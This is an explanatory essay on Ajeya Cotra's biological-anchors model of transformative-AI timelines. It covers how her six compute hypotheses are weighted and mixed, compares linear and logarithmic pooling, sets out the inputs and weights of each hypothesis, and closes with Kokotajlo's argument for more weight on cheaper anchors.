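# Weighted mixtures of competing hypotheses in compute-based AI timeline models

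## What the forecast estimates and what a mixture of hypotheses is

Biological anchors is a method for forecasting when transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to transform the world economy, will arrive. Ajeya Cotra introduced it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). The method uses facts about brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it will take to train such a system. Those facts support several very different estimates. Cotra kept six, gave each a probability, and combined them into one distribution using the probabilities as weights. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved forward to 2040 in 2022 (Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*).

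One can dispute the probabilities assigned to the six hypotheses, the numbers within any one of them, or the growth rates used to convert an amount of computation into a date. The main argument about the model has been over which of these determines its forecast.

### Transformative AI

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra described transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. She measures that impact by economic growth, which transformative AI would make about ten times faster. The world economy now doubles roughly every 25 years. With transformative AI it would double every two and a half, which means yearly growth would rise from about 3% to about 30%. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* gives her threshold as growth of 20–30% a year.

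The definition covers only the AI's effects. Cotra told Filan that she and her colleagues wanted to avoid debates about whether the AI would be a single program or have feelings. The term "transformative AI" is slightly broader than "artificial general intelligence", which means a program that matches human ability at every task. Dates from different sources don't always refer to the same event. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's work, focuses on systems that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. In the forecasting tournament that Hadshar analyses, the event was a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

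Computer prices don't directly give a growth rate, so Cotra uses a proxy. She calls a single trained AI model transformative if many copies of it, running across the economy, would set off the transition. Her estimate of when transformative AI arrives is the year in which someone could afford the computation to train such a model. As she acknowledged to Filan, this proxy could be wrong in either direction. A collection of cheaper, specialised models might set off the transition earlier, or the computation might become affordable before the necessary data or training environments are available.

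### Training computation and its units

Training is the process by which an AI model learns a task. Karnofsky likens it to an enormous amount of trial and error. For example, a speech-recognition model takes in a recording, predicts the words, receives the right answer, and adjusts slightly, millions of times. Each try takes more arithmetic when the model is bigger or the task takes longer to attempt.

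The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. Cotra's central estimate for the speed of the human brain is about 10^15 FLOP per second. Thirty years contain about 10^9 seconds, so a brain growing to adulthood performs about 10^24 FLOP in total.

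Numbers this large are easier to handle by their exponents, and 10^24 is usually written 1e24. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or one step in the exponent, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000. Cotra puts the training run of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, at about 1e23 FLOP and about $1 million. Her estimates of the FLOP needed to train a transformative model span about 22 orders of magnitude. Distances and averages in the model are nearly always calculated from exponents.

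In its guide to Cotra's model, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains why the forecast is based on computation rather than another ingredient of AI. Many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them at scale. Experiments also show that performance improves in a fairly regular way as training runs get larger. And computation has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. Epoch AI adds that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable could serve as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives by any route.

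### Two questions and four parts

It is hard to forecast directly when transformative AI will arrive, because nothing like it has happened before. Cotra breaks the problem into two questions: how much computation would it take to train a transformative model, and when will somebody be able to pay for that much? She can use past trends in prices and budgets to answer the second question, but there is no trend for the first, so she turns to biology.

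In 2021, Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on long, difficult tasks would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. That cost falls as hardware and software improve, while the amount an AI developer can spend rises. He describes the forecast date as the point where the two meet.

Cotra's model has four main parts, as she puts it in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes:

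1. The 2020 training requirement is the number of FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.
3. The price of computation determines how many FLOP a dollar buys in a given year.
4. Willingness to spend is the most that any one developer would pay for a single training run.

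The first part fixes the algorithms at their 2020 state, so Cotra can estimate the requirement once and handle all later improvement separately in the second part. Her requirement is therefore not a prediction of how much computation the eventual training run will use. Cotra stresses that for later years the distribution should put more probability on low levels of computation.

Forecasters can treat better algorithms as either lowering the compute requirement or making the available compute go further, and the arithmetic is the same. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a run of 1e30 FLOP does what took 1e31 before. Forecasters often combine the two as effective compute, which is the computation used times the gain from better algorithms since some base year.

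### A mixture distribution

The first of the four parts is where the six guesses come in. Each is a hypothesis about how much computation would be enough, and each takes the form of a probability distribution, since even someone who accepted the hypothesis would be unsure of the exact figure. Write F1(x) for the probability, if the first hypothesis is right, that x FLOP would be enough. Write F2(x) for the same probability under the second, and so on. A mixture distribution is the weighted sum of these:

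F(x) = w1 F1(x) + w2 F2(x) + ... + wn Fn(x)

The weights w1 to wn are probabilities that add up to 1. Cotra defines each weight as the probability that the minimum computation required roughly follows the distribution that the hypothesis predicts. She reads this loosely, so any successful training run whose size falls squarely within a hypothesis's range counts in favour of that hypothesis, even if the run doesn't resemble the method she had in mind.

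Suppose, as an invented example, that a low hypothesis centres on a requirement of 1e30 FLOP and a high hypothesis centres on 1e38. Each is a bell curve over the exponents with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about 68% of its probability lies within a factor of ten of its central figure. Each has a weight of 50%. The probability that 1e31 FLOP would be enough is 84% under the low hypothesis and practically zero under the high one, so the mixture gives 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 0% = 42%. The table repeats this calculation at other levels of computation. Its last column shows the results of logarithmic pooling, another way of combining the two hypotheses, which is explained below.

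| Computation (FLOP) | Enough, if the cheap hypothesis is right | Enough, if the expensive one is right | Mixture at 50% each | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 1e31 | 84% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| 1e32 | 98% | 0% | 49% | 2% |
| 1e34 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1e36 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 98% |
| 1e38 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 1e39 | 100% | 84% | 92% | 100% |

The mixture's cumulative distribution rises steeply around 1e30, goes almost flat, and rises again around 1e38. Its density has two peaks with almost no probability between them. The height of the flat stretch is the weight on the hypothesis that requires less compute.

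Because of that flat stretch, modest changes in the weights can move the median a lot. With 50% on each hypothesis, the median is 1e34, in the middle of the valley. It drops to about 1e31 with 60% on the lower-compute hypothesis and rises to about 1e37 with 60% on the higher-compute one. This is an extreme case, because the two invented hypotheses are narrow and far apart. Wide, overlapping hypotheses, with others between them, combine into a smoother distribution, which is the sort of shape Cotra had in mind. She told Filan that people's views of AI timelines had been artificially two-humped. One group thought that a computer as powerful as a brain would be enough, any day now, and another thought that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would not get there at all. She did the exercise partly to justify a single, broad hump.

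Cotra's mixture also includes a seventh distribution, for the possibility that all six of her hypotheses underestimate the computation needed. She gives it a weight of about 10% and calls it a "dummy distribution" because it plays no part in the dates, and she assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century where it applies. In the two-hypothesis example, the weights would be 45%, 45% and 10%, and the curve would never rise above 90%, however much computation anyone buys.

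Getting from FLOP to a year takes one more step. For any given year, let S be the most that a developer would spend on one run, D the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and A1 to An the gains from better algorithms since 2020. The gain can differ between hypotheses; Hadshar notes that Cotra estimates a separate rate of progress for each of her six. The probability that somebody can afford to train a transformative model by that year is then

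P = w1 F1(A1 × S × D) + ... + wn Fn(An × S × D)

S and D appear in every term, while each weight and each F appears in only one. In a year when the largest budget buys 1e30 FLOP, the example gives a 25% chance that this is enough with 2020 algorithms, and a 42% chance if algorithms have become ten times as efficient for both hypotheses. But growth in effective compute from 1e32 to 1e36, a factor of 10,000, adds only two percentage points, because the curve is nearly flat in that range.

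### Averages and logarithmic pools

Astral Codex Ten describes Cotra's procedure as turning her guesses into a weighted average. That is right if the things averaged are probabilities, taken at each level of computation. It would be wrong if they were the guesses themselves. The average of the exponents 30 and 38 is 34, so averaging the two estimates gives 1e34 FLOP, a figure that both hypotheses all but rule out. The mixture puts little more than a tenth of one percent on the whole range from 1e33 to 1e35. (Averaging the raw numbers is no better. It gives 5e37, since 1e30 is a rounding error beside 1e38.)

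CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, compares combining forecasts to averaging the opinions of many experts. Statisticians distinguish two standard ways of combining probability judgements. Linear pooling adds the distributions, as Cotra does. Logarithmic pooling raises each density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. In the example, logarithmic pooling produces a single bell curve centred on 1e34, as narrow as the two original curves, with about 68% of its probability between 1e33 and 1e35.

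The two rules give such different results here because a product is large only where every factor is reasonably large, while a sum is large wherever any one term is. Multiplying therefore nearly rules out any region to which even one hypothesis gives almost no probability. This makes sense when all the distributions are partial views of the same quantity and the truth probably lies where they overlap. If instead one of several incompatible accounts is right and nobody knows which, the truth is very unlikely to be at the compromise figure. Cotra defines a weight as the probability that a particular hypothesis is the right one, which fits this second case.

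### Why a forecaster might mix whole hypotheses

A single, very wide estimate would be a simpler way to express uncertainty, but it can distribute probability differently from a mixture with the same mean and spread. In the invented example, the matching curve is centred at 1e34 with a standard deviation of about four orders of magnitude. It puts about 19% of its probability between 1e33 and 1e35, where the mixture puts almost none.

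Evidence also affects a mixture and a single wide curve differently. Suppose a developer completes a training run equivalent to 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the result is not transformative. The low-compute hypothesis had given an 84% chance that this much would be enough, so by Bayes' rule its weight falls from 50% to about 14%, and most of the forecast's probability is then around 1e38 FLOP. A single wide curve would lose only its lower tail and would still centre on about 1e35 FLOP.

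Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy mainly needed to know whether there was a plausible case, in the tens of percent, for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If there was, it would put more money into AI risk and direct that money at particular institutions and technologies. Such a funder wants to know how much probability the forecast gives to low compute requirements, and why. In a mixture, each part of the total probability has its own argument, so a reader who rejects an argument can change its weight and leave the rest alone. Most of the criticism Cotra had received by the time of the interview was about particular hypotheses. People argued that the computation a brain performs in one lifetime would be enough, or that nothing less than the computation performed over all of evolution would do, rather than telling her to shift a curve by some number of orders of magnitude.

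## The case for weighting six biological anchors

Cotra gets four of her six hypotheses from a single formula. For the other two, she adds up the computation that brains have done, over either one human lifetime or the whole of evolution. She works through all six in the third part of her report and then assigns each a weight. She told Filan that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise".

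### The formula and its inputs

The formula covers the three neural network hypotheses (short, medium and long horizon) and the genome hypothesis:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP a model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. In an example from Cotra that Epoch AI quotes, a model performs a thousand times as many FLOP per second as a brain but also processes text a thousand times as fast, so its F is about the same as the brain's.

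P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters. H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of subjective time in one data point.

The estimate of F starts with the human brain, which has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse fires about once a second. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith, in a separate report, counts each firing as one to ten FLOP, which leads to the central figure of 1e15 FLOP per second. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each would have to do an enormous amount of computation to change the total. Carlsmith examined the places where extra computation might occur and found most of them implausible, though many people object that such a mysterious organ must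 be doing more. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long review of Cotra's work, gives Carlsmith's range as 1e13 to 1e17, or four orders of magnitude.

Cotra then adjusts for the difference between a brain and a machine. A transformative model could be less general than a person, which might save one order of magnitude. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Eyes have many more megapixels than cameras and take fewer resources to make. Solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do, but take far more resources to manufacture. She guesses that AI designs in 2020 were a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, which leaves F one order of magnitude above the brain's compute, at about 1e16.

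Cotra estimates P from F using the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. A typical network does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs. A model working at human speed would need to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Synapses fire at about that rate, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and human reaction times are 100 to 250 milliseconds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F of 1e16 would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra expects researchers to aim for few parameters, because that reduces the data they need. She settles on about 3e14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

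Cotra bases K and α mainly on the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, which relate a language model's size to the data and computation used to train it. They tested models with up to a billion parameters, and the pattern seemed to hold for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In a worked example, Cotra sets K at 1,700 and α at 0.8. With 3e14 parameters, those values give about 6.5e14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

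If the true F is ten times higher than estimated, P is too, so the model needs about six times as many data points and the total under the neural network hypotheses rises by a factor of about 60. Cotra told Filan that the brain's FLOP per second is the most important number in the exercise, since it enters every hypothesis directly or indirectly.

Filan also asked how much the estimate depends on the quality of today's algorithms. Cotra conceded that it depends on them very little, and that someone could have made most of the argument in the 1960s and centred it in the same place, even though training was then perhaps one to three orders of magnitude less efficient. She tried to deal with this by comparing current technologies with their natural counterparts, a comparison that would have looked worse in 1960, and by making the distribution for model size wide enough that ten years of algorithmic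 progress in either direction would barely change it.

### How long a data point is

With these values of F, P, K and α, the formula gives about 6.5e30 FLOP for each second of H. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and thinks any value from one second to several years is plausible.

A language model's prediction of the next word can be scored at once, so one word can be a data point. A StarCraft program might play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A student who works on a maths problem for an hour before checking the answer gets one data point an hour. Natural selection gets about one data point per animal lifetime, which is whether the animal reproduced.

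Long horizons differ from ordinary noise. Developers can deal with noise by training on more examples in parallel, and the tasks behind the scaling laws already include some noise. But horizons had been growing as researchers took on harder tasks. In 2015, Atari-playing programs were trained to do well over the next seven seconds. By 2020, programs for StarCraft and Dota 2 were trained to do well over minutes. Cotra expected the trend to continue as tasks became more like real work.

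Cotra's argument for a horizon of months or years starts from the fact that current methods learn slowly. Nearly all of them use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of examples. Professional StarCraft and Dota 2 players train for a few years, while AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft and OpenAI's Dota program played about 7,000 years. Cotra thinks that a single transformative model would have to learn new jobs or fields of research about as quickly as a person does, because its training data couldn't cover them all. SGD had been around for decades without a dramatic gain in efficiency, so she doubts that researchers will write a fast enough learning algorithm by hand. She thinks they are more likely to use SGD to find a model with its own, better way of learning, which is known as meta-learning. Animals probably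 acquired their ability to learn in a similar way, through selection over generations that lasted months or years. If so, it may take months or years of simulated experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

Meta-learning hadn't achieved much by 2020, and Cotra uses the formula to show why that may not count against her view. Suppose a developer wants a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, in about an hour. She assumes its size would have to fall between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with about 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. Training it would take about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices, and hardly anybody would pay that for a program that learns video games.

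But she also lists several ways to shorten the horizon. Human feedback can stand in for distant results, as when adults praise children for doing homework that will benefit them years later. Developers could train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together, much as people do when they plan. Some skills also carry over from short problems to long ones, so a model that learns the rules of arithmetic on small numbers should be able to apply them to large ones. Some valuable work already consists of short episodes, such as deciding whether to invest in a company. Cotra thinks models with horizons of a few minutes could automate, or make much more efficient, more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, in areas such as customer service and routine coding.

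Any real task would mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon can take almost any value. In one simple version, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Cotra began her research thinking long-horizon skills would account for most of the training compute and ended it very unsure. She believes differing intuitions on this point explain much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she spoke to.

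She splits the range into three equal parts, which she calls somewhat arbitrary, since they are slices of one continuous quantity. Short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a midpoint of about 32 seconds. Medium horizons run from 1,000 to a million seconds, with a midpoint of 8.8 hours. Long horizons run from a million to a billion seconds, with a midpoint of one year. (Her text gives the bottom of the long range as 8.8 hours, which is evidently a slip, because each range is supposed to span three orders of magnitude.)

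Multiplying the central values gives 2e32, 2e35 and 2e38 FLOP. Her stated medians are lower, at 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38 FLOP. They come from a simulation that draws each input from a distribution, and the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians.

### Genome, lifetime and evolution

The genome hypothesis keeps F at 1e16 but takes P from the human genome, which holds about 7.5e8 bytes. Evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, not through all possible large brains, and perhaps researchers can do something similar. Cotra assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years, because training would again have to find an ability that took evolution many generations. Her median is about 3e33 FLOP.

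Cotra considers two readings of this hypothesis. In the first, researchers build a network with so few parameters. She is quite sceptical of this, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in today's networks. If that were easy, somebody would already have done it to save money. In the second, the genome only indicates how much of an ordinary network's training has to have a long horizon. She finds this more plausible, but she also gives evidence against it. A mouse's genome is about as big as a human's. If genome size set the cost, training the game-learning model would cost $2 million to $3 million instead of $200 million, yet several groups had tried meta-learning by 2020 without producing anything like that model. Astral Codex Ten doubts that genome size is very informative, because the Japanese canopy plant's genome is fifty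 times larger than ours.

The lifetime hypothesis starts from the 1e24 FLOP that a brain performs on the way to adulthood. Cotra raises this by three orders of magnitude, to a median of 1e27 with a long tail towards higher values, mainly because existing models already need far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Other technologies also support the increase. Human inventions tend to use one to three orders of magnitude more energy than their natural counterparts to run, but three to five orders more to manufacture, and training is more like manufacture. Babies may also have a head start, such as an inborn feel for faces or physical objects.

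Cotra sees two ways the lifetime hypothesis could be true. A model much smaller than a brain might be enough and could learn from data points of 1 to 10 seconds, or researchers might find a way, within a few years, to train a large model on vastly less data than current trends imply. She considers both unlikely.

Cotra estimates the evolution anchor by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the computation that all animals were doing at any one moment. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 1e16 seconds. Most animals are tiny, so she treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a small worm that performs about 1e4 FLOP per second. With 1e21 of them alive at a time, the total is 1e25 FLOP per second. All humans alive today perform about 7e24 FLOP per second, but there were far fewer humans for most of history. At 1e25 FLOP per second, 1e16 seconds of evolution comes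 to 1e41 FLOP.

Cotra spent the least time on the evolution hypothesis, and later critics have argued for a higher figure than her median of 1e41 FLOP. She thinks researchers could do much better than natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations, so her distribution has a long tail towards lower values. She doesn't lower the median, partly because she may have undercounted by leaving out whatever came before true neurons. A large cut would also put the evolution hypothesis below the long-horizon one, which makes little sense because the evolution hypothesis assumes that our training methods are less efficient than SGD appears to be.

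### Cutting off the low end

Some of these distributions put probability on amounts of computation that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra argues that if AlphaStar's million-dollar run of 1e23 FLOP had been enough for transformative AI, some company would have built it already, or at least built something with a massive economic effect.

Cotra sets the probability below 1e23 FLOP to about zero in each distribution and leaves the probability above 1e27 unchanged. Between those points, the share she keeps rises linearly with the exponent, so she keeps half the probability at 1e25. This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution, about 10% of the short-horizon one, and less than 5% of each of the others. She then rescales each distribution so that it adds up to 1. The adjustment raises the lifetime median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP.

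Rescaling hides the loss, since a distribution that lost 30% of its probability sums to one again. Cotra therefore also lowers the weights of the hypotheses that lost the most. She describes the effect on the lifetime hypothesis as almost a factor of two. A 30% loss alone would only multiply its weight by 0.7, so the rest of the reduction has to come from other evidence.

People with short timelines objected to this step, saying that she overestimated how efficient markets are and was ruling out their view in advance. She partly accepted the second charge, telling Filan that she had trouble believing transformative AI would cost a million dollars and nobody had made it. At $30 billion, she would be indifferent about whether somebody would have done it already. She thinks her dates would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten, if she had put little faith in efficient markets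 and expected AI's economic effects to arrive suddenly.

### The weights

The table lists the hypotheses from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Hypothesis | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
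| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | no estimate | 10% | 100% |

Some summaries of the report give different figures. Epoch AI gives 15% to the short-horizon hypothesis and 20% to the long-horizon one, with medians of 1e32 and 1e37. Astral Codex Ten has the same weights as Cotra but puts the three neural network hypotheses at 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36. The table uses Cotra's figures.

Cotra set the weights for the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses by subtraction, not by judging each one directly. She first estimated a 90% chance that the evolution hypothesis or one requiring less compute would be enough, then an 80% chance for the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute. Her direct estimates for the four hypotheses requiring the least compute add up to 65%. Subtracting that from 80% left 15% for the long-horizon hypothesis, and subtracting 80% from 90% left 10% for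 evolution.

Cotra's 80% rests on treating the long-horizon hypothesis as a "naive default" that errs on the side of caution. The hypothesis assumes a model ten times the size of a brain, a data requirement that grows as it does in existing models, and no shortcut for learning long-horizon skills. The true requirement would be higher only if SGD could not find a transformative model even with that much computation, or if one of these quantities were wrong by orders of magnitude. Cotra sees no strong reason to be confident of either. SGD had already produced useful abilities, especially in language. The framework also implies that the AI of 2020 should be much less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee, which she thought was not obviously wrong.

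Short horizons get 20% because several researchers she spoke to thought that learning to predict what happens next might take up most of the training compute. Medium horizons get the most, 30%, because if the default horizon is several months, the shortcuts she lists might well cut it by two or three orders of magnitude, to hours or days. Cutting it to seconds or minutes would take five or six orders of magnitude. The genome gets 10%, almost entirely because of its second interpretation. The lifetime hypothesis gets 5%, partly because of the low-end cut and partly because, as she told Filan, models "always take longer to learn that task than humans do".

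Cotra gives 80% to long horizons or a hypothesis that requires less compute. She could see a reasonable person giving about one-third, but not much less. She thinks a 25% chance that none of the hypotheses is right would be defensible, but can't see how anyone would defend 50%.

Adopting any of these alternative weights means changing others in the table. If "none of these" gets 25%, only 75% is left for all six hypotheses, less than the 80% she gives to the first five. If the first five get only one-third, the four that require less compute than long horizons have to shrink from 65% to less than half of that, and two-thirds of the probability goes to evolution and "none of these". Her running total passes 50% at the medium-horizon hypothesis. Under the one-third weighting, it would pass 50% at the evolution hypothesis, and the median requirement would be several orders of magnitude higher.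 The range that Cotra calls defensible therefore allows very different forecasts.

### If none of the hypotheses is right

Cotra thinks it unlikely that the 2020 requirement is higher than all six hypotheses predict, largely because AI had already been much more efficient than evolution. The AlphaStar run used less computation than the world's early animals performed in a single second. If machine learning were as inefficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish. 1e41 FLOP is 18 orders of magnitude more than AlphaStar used. Developers could train a model a hundred million times bigger than any existing one, on far more data than it would need according to the scaling laws, without exceeding that amount. She doubts that even experts have good reason to be sure that such a large run would fail, since most have never considered it.

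Her cautious rule assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century if no amount of computation in the biological range is enough. This caps the forecast at the probability that some amount in that range is enough, so someone who put that probability at 10% could never get a forecast above 10% from the model, however far computing prices fell.

Cotra lowers the share for "none of these" from 10% in 2020 to 3% by 2100 to allow for conceptual breakthroughs, and she redistributes the difference among the six hypotheses in proportion to their weights. When she held the share at 10% throughout during her interview with Filan, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 dropped from almost 80% to about 70%. The curve also became oddly flat after 2080 but hardly changed at earlier dates.

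The relative weights of the six hypotheses stay fixed over time. Cotra considered letting them change, so that the lifetime hypothesis might have a 5% chance of being right in 2020 and a 50% chance by 2080, once researchers had worked out how to make models learn that efficiently. She decided against it because she would have had to make up how the weights changed, and she didn't think the changes were important.

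### The headline dates

Cotra turned this distribution into dates using forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052, and almost 80% by 2100. Epoch AI's table lists about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In the interview, Cotra gave the model's median as 2053 and said she had rounded it to 2050.

That leaves about 22% for no transformative AI by 2100. At most three points can come from the "none of these" share, which has shrunk to 3% by then. The other 19 come from cases where one of the six hypotheses is right but nobody can afford the computation even in 2100. These would mostly involve the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses.

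Astral Codex Ten's later review concluded that a median in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", but it also found that most of the report's assumptions had held up better than those of critics at the time.

### Why use biology at all

Filan raised an obvious alternative with Cotra, which is to look at what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today, and extrapolate. Cotra calls this "subjective impressiveness extrapolation" and objects that people disagree about what to put on the vertical axis. Someone who measures progress by the share of jobs AI has automated might say 0.1% and conclude that transformative AI is a thousand years away. Someone else might say that vision, hearing, motor control and language are more or less solved, so transformative AI is a couple of years away. Progress could also be measured on a scale from bee to fish to bird to primate, or from baby to toddler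 to schoolchild. Most people who forecast this way choose one of these measures and become overconfident in it. Cotra thinks they would be less certain than she is if they took all the measures seriously.

Cotra's own axis, training computation, can at least be measured. Filan wondered whether this created false precision, since there is no guarantee that AI will follow biology. She replied that her personal distribution is somewhat wider than the model's for this reason, but that her uncertainty spans roughly 10 to 80 years rather than being spread evenly from one year to a thousand. She thinks the anchors moderate forecasts at both extremes, because anyone who expects transformative AI almost immediately has to explain why nobody has built it yet, and anyone who rules it out for a very long time has to explain why even as much computation as evolution used wouldn't be enough.

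The method also doesn't depend on anyone having a new idea. Cotra estimated how much computation would let researchers train a transformative model within a few years if they had it today. A breakthrough in the meantime would bring transformative AI earlier than the model predicts. This is also why pessimists about machine learning can use the framework. They can put most of their weight on the evolution anchor and get a late date without arguing about anything else. Karnofsky called the result the forecast he found most informative, although he listed its complexity among his caveats.

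Cotra checked how much her choice of weights mattered by first weighting all the hypotheses equally, then weighting only the three neural network hypotheses equally. In both cases the median and the probability of transformative AI within 30 years were close to her own. When Filan pressed her, she conceded that equal weights gave quite different probabilities for the next 5 and 10 years. The table shows why, since an equal split of the 90% would triple the weight on the lifetime hypothesis. The difference matters because Open Philanthropy cared most about whether transformative AI could come soon. Her check supports the median much better than the early part of the curve, and she said in the interview that she trusted the median most.

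Cotra was also somewhat reassured by a 2017 survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace, which she remembered as giving a 50% chance by 2050 or 2060, though small differences in the wording of the questions changed the answers a lot. Astral Codex Ten expressed more concern about this kind of agreement. Four of the six hypotheses produce dates within 20 years of 2050, even though their inputs are uncertain by many orders of magnitude and two of the hypotheses are quite exotic. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the hypotheses share an estimate for the brain and forecasts of prices and spending, so an error in any of these would shift all the dates together.

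When Filan asked what would change her weights, Cotra said evidence about horizons would. She imagined a puzzle game in the style of *Baba Is You*, with enough levels to train on, where a good player needs an hour to solve a level and gets no score or feedback until the end. If the compute needed to master the game matched a horizon of half an hour or more, that would support the hypotheses that require more compute. If a model learned it with much less compute, she would put a lot more weight on short horizons. At the time of the 2021 interview, she knew of no work that had studied effective horizon length directly.

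## The case for putting more weight on the cheaper anchors

Cotra's 2020 table puts a combined 35% probability on the long-horizon hypothesis, the evolution hypothesis, and the possibility that even evolution's computation would fall short. Some people who liked her method thought this was too much and argued for more weight on hypotheses that require less computation. By 2022, Cotra had moved a good part of the way towards their view.

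### What a trillion times more computation could build

Cotra asks how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo instead asks what people could do with a given amount of computation. He imagines that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, so that DeepMind could spend 1e35 FLOP on a program like AlphaStar instead of 1e23. He then asks whether somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. In Cotra's terms, he is asking for the probability that the 2020 training requirement is 1e35 FLOP or less.

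He describes five projects that would fit the budget. OmegaStar is a version of AlphaStar ten million times bigger, about the size of a human brain. Its developers train it on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, giving it as much practice on each as AlphaStar had on StarCraft. That takes about 1e34 FLOP, a tenth of the budget, and they use the rest to train it to predict text, images and video. Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model that has 1e17 parameters, nearly a million times as many as GPT-3. Developers then chain many calls to the model into a kind of bureaucracy, in which some calls split a task into pieces and others complete them. They run 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, copy the best, and repeat for 50,000 generations.

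Crystal Nights simulates evolution in a virtual world. Cotra estimates that this would take 1e41 FLOP, so the project has to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo thinks that may be possible if the designers start with large-brained land animals, let big brains run on little energy, and breed for intelligence instead of reproduction. Neuromorph simulates a scanned brain in detail, at about 1e17 FLOP per second, and fills in whatever the scanner missed with plausible guesses. One simulated year takes about 1e25 FLOP, which leaves enough compute to try 100,000 variants in each of 100,000 rounds. Skunkworks uses detailed simulations to search for better engineering designs, and Kokotajlo isn't sure it would matter much.

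Kokotajlo's answer is 90%, and he says it would be 99% if he trusted only his own reasoning. Cotra's distribution has its median at roughly 1e35, so her answer is about 50%. Kokotajlo estimates that someone who settled on 80% would have a median date of around 2040 instead of 2050.

The argument is strong largely because any one of its five routes would be enough, but the routes could fail together. Kokotajlo later wrote that some people he had talked to gave answers below 80%, and he listed ways they might be right. For example, the scaling laws might break. The GPT models had followed a steady trend over about five orders of magnitude, but nothing guarantees another five. A break would weaken the case for both OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7).

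A critic also complained that the numbers sound big but are hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much ability 50,000 generations of selection would produce. Kokotajlo replied that he had left that step to the reader's intuition, and that the real argument was to extend measured scaling trends to systems of this size. I think that concession matters, because it makes the argument depend mostly on the trends rather than the five projects.

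A rough calculation, which comes from neither author, can estimate how far Cotra's weights would have to move to give his answer. It treats each hypothesis as a bell curve over the exponents, with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, centred on the median in Cotra's table (or on 1e27 for the lifetime hypothesis, its median before the low-end cut). It then applies her cut, which removes 32% of the lifetime curve and 7% of the short-horizon curve, compared with her figures of about 30% and 10%. The resulting mixture gives 48% at 1e35 FLOP. The approximation is therefore close enough to use.

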